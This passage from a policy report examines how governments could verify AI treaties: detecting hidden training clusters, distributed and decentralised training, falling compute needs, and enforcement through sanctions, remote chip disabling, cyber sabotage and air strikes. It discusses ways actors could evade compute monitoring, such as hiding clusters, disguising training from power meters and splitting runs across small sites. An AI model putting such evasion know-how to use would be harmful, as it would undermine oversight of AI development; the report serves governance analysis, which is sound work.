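| 100 | 0.15 MW | Packaged air conditioners | Almost any commercial building |

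### Construction, cooling and heat

Epoch AI uses satellite images to date the construction of data centres. Even low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put up the walls. Sharper images show the cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation that mark out an AI data centre. Most sites open in stages over months or years, so an analyst has many chances to notice one.

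Cooling equipment is the most useful sign that a building is a data centre rather than a warehouse. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres but produces enough heat to need cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building would be unusual. Smaller clusters are harder to identify, because 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a supermarket and 100 fit in a shipping container.

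Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of the smallest detectable site on a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. At Colossus's power use per chip, 10 MW would run about 6,700 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one analysis cannot establish the exact limit, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

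The program's success with known data centres also doesn't show how many other buildings it would flag by mistake. If a search covered a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 sites.

Infrared images can show whether a building is in use. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. Each pixel covers about 3.5 metres, and the heat from the cooling systems and substations is visible. This supports the claim by Scher and colleagues that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually have a distinctive heat signature. But the Texas site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and the heat doesn't show what the machines inside are computing.

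### Power use and equipment purchases

Electricity companies can look for customers whose demand is high and hardly changes between day and night. A 15 MW cluster fits that description, but so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some using up to 500 MW. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at 335 to 1,325, and probably missed some in China. A 1.5 MW cluster's demand is too ordinary to attract attention.

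Scher and colleagues would therefore use power records to decide where to send inspectors. In Appendix D of their draft agreement, which sets out how governments would find existing chips, they suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. They note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve such plants. A country could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible from above. Power records would be less helpful if a site generated its own electricity or a hostile government controlled the records.

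Power readings can reveal much more once inspectors are inside a known building. The chips in a training cluster usually work in step, so the site's power use follows a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a meter can detect training at a site whose operator has declared only inference. The method needs at least two readings a second. It divides the readings into short windows and checks each for signs of training, with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each window.

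One such alarm is weak evidence, so a simple version of the test waits for more alarms than chance would explain. It wrongly flagged two of 2,000 innocent sites after a day of readings. Even the best-disguised training set off several times as many alarms as inference did, so the test would eventually detect it. Most ways of disguising training failed, and the few that made detection harder slowed the training or made it less effective. This is good evidence that a meter can expose a false declaration, but someone must first find the site and install the meter.

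Purchases of other equipment could also point to a hidden cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a design in which 8,192 chips need 292 network switches. An order for several hundred switches would be unusual from anyone except a cloud company, but a cluster of 1,000 chips needs only a few dozen. Large electrical transformers are weaker evidence, because factories and power companies buy them too.

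Most of these physical signs will fade as chips become more efficient. *Google Omaha*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre catalogue, estimates that the site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 MW for computing equipment, or 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch expects the site to have 904,000 using 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each. At that rate, a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would need 4.4 MW plus cooling, well below the size at which Clymer's program worked. An agreement that kept the same limit on computing capacity would therefore become harder to enforce each year.

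### What Epoch AI's catalogue finds and misses

Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch looks only for large sites and works from public sources, so a government with spies and legal powers should find more. Still, outsiders can overlook much of the world's computing capacity even when most owners are not hiding it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch accepts that some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumour or existing database mentions them.

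Even after a site is found, it may remain unclear who uses it and whether its chips are connected. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha data centre but marks this as speculative. It also generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A listing is therefore good evidence of a large stock of chips, but not proof that they form a single training cluster.

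Ownership records cover more chips than images do. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, because a million H100s using as much power per chip as Colossus would need 1,500 MW, more than the largest known data centre. A hidden cluster is much more likely to have tens of thousands of chips.

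### Sales records

A sale leaves a record whether the buyer orders 16 chips or 100,000. Under Appendix D, governments would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from companies that build servers, including Dell and Supermicro. They would then compare these records with the clusters that owners had declared. Scher and colleagues expect this to help even with secret government projects, because these probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

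The smuggling cases show the weakness of this method. A seller's records may name a front company, and resale in China often leaves no record that foreign officials can obtain. Appendix D proposes that officials watch the black market, including the workshops that repair AI chips. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers within their own countries. These stings could catch private smugglers but would be of little use against a government hiding its own cluster.

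### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

A large AI project involves many people who could reveal it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors that developers named for three models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out the workers who built and maintained the data centres.

The number of people matters because any one of them can expose the project. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of revealing it in a given month, the chance that somebody does so within *m* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nm*). If *p* is one in a thousand, a project with 200 people has a 91% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 50 people has a 45% chance. But nobody knows the value of *p*, and a government could lower it by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. AI systems may also soon do much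 of the work, which would reduce *n*. And a leak only helps others find the cluster if whoever receives the information believes it.

Governments can make whistleblowing easier. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular private meetings between employees and foreign inspectors, so that an employer could not tell who had spoken. Inspectors could also interview staff and check their accounts for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies could recruit informants, intercept messages or break into computers without the other government's cooperation.

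Appendix D rates how useful each method would be for checking another country's declarations.

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and informants | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use |
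| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Some use | – |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

These ratings are the judgement of Scher and colleagues, and no trial has tested them. The researchers are confident in whistleblowers because they expect governments to sign such an agreement only when fear of AI is widespread, in which case some employees on a secret project would share that fear. This reasoning is weaker for a country that rejected the agreement because its leaders and engineers thought the danger was exaggerated.

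### Inspections of suspect sites

An inspector who enters a large data centre will recognise it at once from the server racks and cooling equipment, but it is hard to know which building to enter. Random sampling works well in Shavit's plan because a forbidden run leaves evidence on many chips. It works much less well for finding a single hidden cluster. If the cluster could be in any of 10,000 buildings, inspectors choosing at random would have to visit 9,000 of them for a 90% chance of finding it.

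Inspectors could visit every known data centre above 10 MW, since there are probably no more than one or two thousand. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate is enough power for 100 chips, and a hidden cluster might be in a building that nobody has listed as a data centre. Inspectors therefore need a tip from another source to find small clusters. Inspections also need permission, and under MIRI's draft the United States or China could refuse it on its own territory.

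### Why MIRI would follow the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance when each could use a major state's resources to cheat. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but expect to learn more from the chips, for three reasons.

MIRI's researchers think a state could probably hide clusters of around 5,000 chips. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and many existing buildings have that much power. Small clusters would still matter if a developer could split a training run across many of them. The researchers returned to this danger in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

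They also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI. If a treaty covered every large data centre, inspectors would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips. Inspectors would also ask to enter sites that run classified government networks, and many governments would refuse.

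Finally, the narrow supply chain makes monitoring production much easier than searching a country.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They would have inspectors check random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, to make sure that nobody was diverting large numbers to an undeclared cluster. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence would each provide a separate check. They class satellite images, supplier records and searches for undeclared sites as supplementary, because a determined state could evade them. However, a state that hides a data centre from satellites needs more builders and specialist contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

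Both studies expect the more advanced technical checks to take years to develop, and whistleblower programmes and interviews to be ready sooner. Appendix D is more optimistic about satellites than either study, partly because its high rating begins at 10,000 H100-equivalents, while Scher and Thiergart worry about clusters half that size. Whether the owner is trying to hide the cluster also matters, because satellites are good at finding a large company's undeclared data centre but less reliable against a government that has planned for them.

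The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers are not independent of each other. Aaron Scher is a lead author of both MIRI documents and commented on Baker and colleagues' draft.

Tracking new chips also does not locate those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new chips at any scale because production is so concentrated, but that as an agreement lowers the permitted cluster size, the search for existing chips is the first part to fail. If tracking began now and worked perfectly, governments would have to search only for chips made earlier, and that stock would shrink as the chips wore out. The longer governments wait to start tracking, the more untracked chips they will have to find.

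### Deliberately hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. If owners are trying to hide them, the two cannot rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They do not give a probability for either case.

Teague and colleagues examined the much-discussed possibility of a data centre on the seabed. Seawater would cool the chips, and existing undersea power cables can carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW that 100,000 H100s would need. Heat sensors probably would not detect the data centre unless it was in shallow, calm water. Maintenance is a much greater obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many such faults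 require a technician to replace or clean a part, which is very hard inside a sealed underwater capsule.

Building the site would also attract attention. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, of which perhaps 20 to 30 are suitable for power cables, and outsiders can usually track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state willing to accept long delays might attempt it, and that an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry is more likely. There is less evidence about those options, and the best comparison is with secret nuclear plants.

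### The comparison with Natanz and Fordow

Iran began building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2000. The plant escaped public notice for about two years, until an exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002, although American intelligence may have known of it earlier. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first visited in February 2003. Iran argued that it had broken no rule, because its agreement at the time required it to declare a plant only six months before nuclear material arrived.

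Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, remained secret for longer. Iran declared it to the IAEA in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders announced its existence. US officials said intelligence agencies had been following the site for several years. Iran told inspectors that construction had started in 2007, but satellite images showed work there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Those images were useful for finding the plant only once someone knew that the tunnel mattered.

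In both cases the information came from outside the inspection system. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A treaty body searching for AI clusters would probably also depend on American and Chinese intelligence, and each government would have to decide how much to reveal about its sources.

Both plants came to light before they had enriched any uranium, which is encouraging. But the two cases are a biased sample, because sites that remain secret do not appear in the historical record. The record therefore cannot show what share of secret sites governments find.

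In some ways, a large data centre should be easier to find than a centrifuge plant. Centrifuges use little electricity, whereas 100,000 H100s need as much as a small city. Iran could make its own centrifuges, while only a few companies make advanced AI chips. But a hidden cluster could pass for an ordinary data centre, and those are common, while a tunnel into a mountain near a military base has few innocent explanations.

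Governments would also have less time to act than they had with Fordow, which did not begin enriching uranium until more than two years after its exposure. That delay gave them time to negotiate and impose sanctions. xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, inside an existing factory building. Once running, 10,000 H100s could pass the limit in MIRI's treaty in little more than a day, although a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about five months. Governments might therefore have time to find a cluster during a very large run, but they would have to find it before its owner switched it on if the run was near the treaty's limit.

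An enrichment plant also leaves physical evidence of what it has processed. Inspectors who wiped surfaces at Natanz in 2003 found particles of enriched uranium. A training run leaves no such residue, so if the owner copied the finished model elsewhere and erased the records, inspectors who arrived a week later might find the chips but no evidence of what they had been used for.

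## Will dangerous training still need a large cluster?

A cluster of 10,000 H100s is much easier to find than one of 100, so every tracking proposal depends on dangerous training needing many chips in a few places. Developers could remove that need by spreading a run across many small sites, or by learning to train equally capable models with so little computation that a small cluster is enough.

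### Why ordinary training happens in one place

To speed up training, developers usually give each of many groups of chips a full copy of the model. Each group processes a different part of the batch and calculates a correction to the weights. The groups then average their corrections, apply the result and start the next batch with identical copies. The chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, and one slow group holds up all the others.

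A correction contains a number for every weight, so it is as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, each exchange of corrections would take about eight days over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years. Developers avoid this delay by putting the chips in one building and connecting them with very fast links.

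### Training with rare communication

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a method that lets sites work alone for much longer. Suppose *M* sites start with the same weights, *θ*. Each trains its own copy for *H* steps, and site *m* ends with weights *θₘ*. The sites then calculate their average change,

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θₘ*)

and use it to update the shared weights, from which they all start again. The simplest update is *θ* − Δ, which is the average of all the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better models by also carrying over part of the previous updates. They could let sites take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which reduced the data sent by a factor of 500. Later methods also compress each exchange by rounding the numbers and sending only the largest changes.

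Splitting training across more sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, a developer would need six times as much computation to get the same model, but nobody has tested the trend with anywhere near that many sites.

### What developers have demonstrated

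*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest collaborative training run over the internet. At least 70 participants contributed, up to 20 at a time, and each was expected to have at least eight B200 chips. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, spent much longer on each exchange even though its model was far smaller. Google DeepMind (2026) used faster links to train a model across four regions of the United States.

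| Run | Weights | Chips | Efficiency or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s | Chips computed 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups, usually of eight B200s | Chips computed 94.5% of the time |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions, linked at 2–5 gigabits a second | Test scores equal to ordinary training |

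The percentages measure how long the chips were busy, not whether the model learned less from each hour of work. Test scores are better evidence of how well it learned. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on some other tests. After Covenant-72B and K2, a centrally trained model of similar size, were trained further for conversation, Covenant-72B scored 63.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, well below K2's 79%. These results show that the method works for a model of this size, but they are little evidence of whether it can match current models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023.

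Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). That is almost half the limit in MIRI's treaty. Each participant's eight B200s equal about 20 H100s, slightly more than the 16 that the treaty would leave unmonitored. INTELLECT-1's groups of eight H100s would have been small enough. The treaty would count all the linked groups as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the groups were working together. Covenant-72B does not show how hard it would be to discover this, because it was an open project that coordinated its participants through a public blockchain.

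Large companies spread their training across sites for other reasons, such as finding enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Another reason is reliability. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which sites do not wait for one another, so a fault at one site does not stop the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single synchronised system did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for 16 independent groups. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

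This kind of distributed training is a smaller problem for inspectors, because each site is still a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* also expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they train this way.

### How far training over the internet could grow

At the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier runs. The computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade.

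Growth may already be slowing. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, whose report was published about 15 months earlier. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and other projects are trying different designs. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by a supporter, says that in June the company Pluralis ran training for an 8-billion-weight model across thousands of GPUs, including gaming cards.

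Epoch AI's forecast is more reassuring about whether decentralised training will reach the frontier than about whether it will exceed a fixed limit. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network that matched it would be well behind the leading companies but could carry out a run about 20 times the size of MIRI's limit.

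The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller goes further and argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. Mueller's argument is convincing for small models, but the chips for large ones still come from a few factories, so governments can limit the supply even if they cannot see how owners connect them.

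### How cheaper algorithms change the calculation

Better training methods would help even a developer with a single small cluster. MIRI's timetable for clusters of different sizes assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A more cautious figure for real clusters is 4 × 10¹⁴, about 40% of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 16 would take about five years.

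Now suppose that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years it would have fallen 27-fold, so 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 67 days. To finish in 29 days, a developer would need 37 chips instead of 1,000.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from historical data. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how long 16 H100s would need to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, with a tenfold rate added for illustration.

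| Start of the run | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| In 1 year | 20 months | 6 months | 30 days |
| In 2 years | 6.6 months | 18 days | 12 hours |
| In 3 years | 67 days | 1.8 days | 12 minutes |

The last column assumes that the highest estimate holds for three years, a 216,000-fold improvement, and it would be unwise to expect that. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Governments could have little warning of another jump that size.

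The table does not show when 16 chips become dangerous, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. If training one would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, 16 chips could do it in 67 days only after more than nine years of threefold yearly progress, or two and a half years at the 60-fold rate. Uncertainty about how much computation is dangerous therefore matters as much as uncertainty about the rate of progress.

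### Reinforcement learning and longer running times

A limit on training may also miss some of the computation that makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so it can run on scattered chips. The company Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model. According to Epoch AI, the chips producing attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the weights.

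A rule that counted only the updates would miss four-fifths of the computation in a run like this. A rule could count the attempts too, but inspectors would then have to distinguish them from answers produced for ordinary customers. However, INTELLECT-2 is only weak evidence that scattered training produces better models. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, for reasons that are unclear.

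Slowing the connections between chips, as MIRI's treaty would allow, may also be less effective than it seems. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and outside links that can carry text but not the corrections used in training. Covenant-72B's participants needed upload speeds of only about 110 megabits a second, so inspectors would have to set a very low limit. Even that limit might not stop reinforcement learning if most sites only had to send text.

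Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer. A model trained within the limit might become dangerous this way, and governments would then have to monitor inference as well. Barnett points out that if this took a lot of computation, it might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. A model that can do AI research is a harder case, because it might take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and it could then find training methods that need less computation without another large training run.

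How much of this a training limit misses depends on how developers divide their computing between initial training, reinforcement learning and inference. Company records of that division would show how much the limit misses. Governments could also test whether models trained below the limit gain dangerous abilities when they run for much longer.

### Lowering the limits

The most direct response to training that needs less compute is to reduce the permitted training run and cluster size each year. At the threefold rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one H100 after three to keep the same margin of safety. Inspectors already expect difficulty below 100 chips, and Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for thousands of chips running for months. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher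 and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

Barnett also suggests limiting the memory that an unmonitored cluster may have, because in most distributed training each site must hold a whole copy of the model. This could delay the need to lower the limit on the number of chips. But some methods divide the model between sites, and Pluralis has used one to train a model with 8 billion weights. If others did the same with much larger models, a memory limit would be much less useful.

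Regularly trying to reproduce a fixed level of ability with as little computation as possible would show how long lower limits can work. A limit with a wide margin could last for decades if the smallest successful run shrinks by a third each year, but would last only a few years if it shrinks 60-fold each year.

### Restricting research

MIRI's treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, to try to stop the decline in the computing power that dangerous training needs. Barnett, who helped write the treaty, thinks a halt of more than a few months would probably need restrictions like these. He also thinks progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse, since governments cannot make researchers forget a method. This is a reason for governments to act early if they are going to act.

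Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them away from its secret research. If AI systems could do the research themselves, monitoring a few thousand researchers would achieve much less. If a model repeatedly found ways to greatly reduce the computing power needed for training, with little human help, that would be strong evidence against relying on research restrictions.

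If the restrictions worked, inspectors at monitored facilities would see that models trained with the same amount of computation were no longer getting better. That would be encouraging, but a secret team could still be making progress. Existing estimates of the rate of improvement probably overstate what such a team could achieve, because they come from years of open, well-funded research.

### Whether the largest clusters will keep their lead

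Kryś and colleagues argue that advances in distributed training change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need. The largest companies can adopt any useful method themselves and can also afford expensive components such as fast memory. The same reasoning applies to more efficient algorithms, because a company that can train last year's model with a third of the computation can use the computation it saves to train a better one.

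This is a good argument for expecting the most capable models to come from very large clusters. It supports export controls and MAIM, which both concern who is ahead. It gives much less support to a treaty like MIRI's, which treats a model as dangerous because of what it can do, even if someone else has a better one. Training such a model on a small cluster would still break the halt, even five years after the leaders did it.

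The most useful measurement is the delay between a frontier model gaining an ability and somebody reproducing it on a small or scattered set of chips. A long, stable delay would give governments time to prepare defences before the ability spreads. If the delay shrank to a few months, controlling large clusters would give them little more than a brief warning.

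## Could sanctions, sabotage or air strikes stop a facility?

Finding an unauthorised cluster achieves little unless somebody can stop it. MIRI's enforcement ladder and MAIM's escalation ladder both begin with milder measures and end with physical attack. No publicly known attack has aimed to stop an AI training run. The evidence therefore comes from campaigns against nuclear programmes and from Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, which interrupted ordinary cloud services.

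### Sanctions and supply cut-offs

Sanctions can stop a country from buying more chips, but they don't disable the ones it already has, which could keep working for years. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run about 200 times, a rate equivalent to roughly 8% of the chips a year. If every such fault ruined a chip and the owner could not replace any, a cluster of 10,000 would still have about 7,800 after three years. It would then take about 1.5 days to reach the limit in MIRI's treaty, instead of 1.2.

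Chips may fail faster as they age, but technicians can repair many faults, and an owner can take spares from one part of a cluster to keep the rest running. Sanctions on parts would therefore wear a cluster down over years, too slowly to stop most training runs, which last days or months.

A supply cut-off does more harm to a country that wants to keep up with its rivals. At the recent rate of growth in leading clusters, a country that stayed at today's level would have a sixteenth of the leaders' computing power after three years. This lag helps a treaty much less than it helps export controls or MAIM, because a cluster that has fallen behind can still exceed a fixed limit.

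Sanctions have a poor record against governments already committed to a nuclear programme. North Korea has tested five more bombs since the UN Security Council imposed sanctions over its first test, in October 2006. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges when the Council first sanctioned it that December, and about 19,000 by late 2013. Sanctions did help bring Iran to the 2015 agreement, but by then it had built most of what the Council wanted to prevent. Libya gave up its secret programme in 2003 after years of sanctions, though the invasion of Iraq and the interception of a shipment of centrifuge parts may have mattered as much.

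The threat of sanctions may work better than these cases suggest. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. Countries under sanctions are mostly those that the threat failed to deter, so counting only them understates the policy's effect. Similarly, a credible threat to cut off chips might dissuade many governments from building a forbidden cluster but do little to stop the few that went ahead.

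Chip factories are more exposed than clusters because their machines need constant servicing and parts from a few foreign companies. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, and American equipment makers withdrew staff. Less than a year later Huawei was selling a phone with a fairly advanced processor made by SMIC. The restrictions have kept China's output of AI chips small compared with Nvidia's but have not stopped production.

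### Disabling chips remotely

A government that could switch chips off remotely would not need to attack the building, but an owner could protect a chip from a kill switch by keeping it offline. Operating licences, which RAND's design and Bill Foster's planned bill would use, avoid this weakness if chips stop working when a licence runs out. If each licence covered a month's work, a cluster would stop within a month of the issuer refusing to renew its licences, which is soon enough to interrupt a 90-day run but not a one-day run.

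Some other machines can already be disabled remotely. In 2022 Russian troops stole farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and took some of it to Chechnya, where they found that somebody had locked it remotely, CNN reported. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. In both cases, the manufacturer designed the equipment to stay in contact with its systems.

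AI chips have no publicly known equivalent. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, and the monitoring software it now requires of some foreign cloud companies only reports on the chips. Scher and colleagues say the members of their proposed treaty would still have to develop tamper-resistant controls for chips, and they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. The closest option to remote disabling today is for a cloud company to close a customer's account, which works only if the company owns the chips and is willing to do it.

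A new licensing system would also not cover chips already sold, because nobody can add a protected circuit to them remotely and the owner of a rogue facility would refuse a software update. At the failure rate in Meta's run, half of today's chips would still work in about eight years, although most owners would replace them sooner to save electricity. Chinese manufacturers would have no reason to build American licensing into their chips, and a state can try to break the lock on a chip in its own laboratory.

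Licensing could become useful in the 2030s if governments require it soon and most older chips have worn out by then. Until then, it would mainly affect companies that buy new chips legally.

### Stuxnet and cyber sabotage

The Stuxnet worm's attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is the best-known case of hackers damaging a state's strategic project. Stuxnet made centrifuges spin at harmful speeds while their operators saw normal readings. In late 2009 and early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows nuclear programmes, concluded in December 2010 that Stuxnet could explain the loss.

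Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates were 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of damage was circumstantial. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying its centrifuges, and she thought the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its security.

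The disagreement is partly about what to measure. American officials compared Iran's progress with what they thought it would have achieved without the worm, which nobody can observe. Barzashka looked at the plant's output, which inspectors could measure, but that doesn't show how much more the plant might have produced. Iran's early centrifuges also broke often without sabotage. The evidence supports a setback of some months at one plant, and the two-year estimate is hard to test.

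A training run is in some ways easier to repair than a centrifuge hall, because the developer can go back to a saved copy. If attackers secretly corrupted a run and the developer noticed after 30 days, the developer would lose up to a month of work, plus the time needed to find the fault. An attack that destroyed chips would do more damage, but Stuxnet took years to prepare against a single type of machine and worked only while Iranian engineers didn't know about it.

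Suspicion could cause further delay. According to the New York Times, the Americans wanted unexplained failures to make Iranian engineers doubt their own competence. AI developers who suspected sabotage might disconnect systems, recheck code and question their staff. They would struggle to tell a sabotaged training run from an ordinary failure, because large runs go wrong for many innocent reasons.

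Attacks on supporting services can cause only brief disruption. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, mostly by operating equipment by hand. A data centre with its own generators might not have stopped at all. Cyber sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a project by weeks than by years, unless the attackers can repeat it without the developer learning how to keep them out.

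### Osirak and al-Kibar

Before 2025, Israel had twice destroyed a foreign reactor from the air, and the countries it attacked reacted in very different ways.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, the French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Yudkowsky cites as a precedent, before it began operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme. Iraq had been interested in a bomb, but its government had not committed to building one. After the attack, Saddam Hussein gave the work much more money and many more staff.

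Without the reactor, Iraq tried to enrich uranium in the new programme, which was harder and took longer, and its managers wasted much of the effort. Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to make a weapon by the 1991 Gulf War. The war and the UN inspections that followed ended the programme. Iraq never got a bomb, as defenders of the attack can fairly say, but that outcome also depended on Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981.

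On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials said the following year that it was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the site, allowed inspectors one visit, then refused further access. No public evidence shows that Syria tried to build another reactor.

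Syria had imported its reactor and had little nuclear industry to replace it. Civil war broke out in 2011 and the government later lost control of the area, so nobody can say how long the attack alone would have delayed the programme. Iraq, by contrast, had enough money, scientists and political will to start again in secret.

### Iran's enrichment plants

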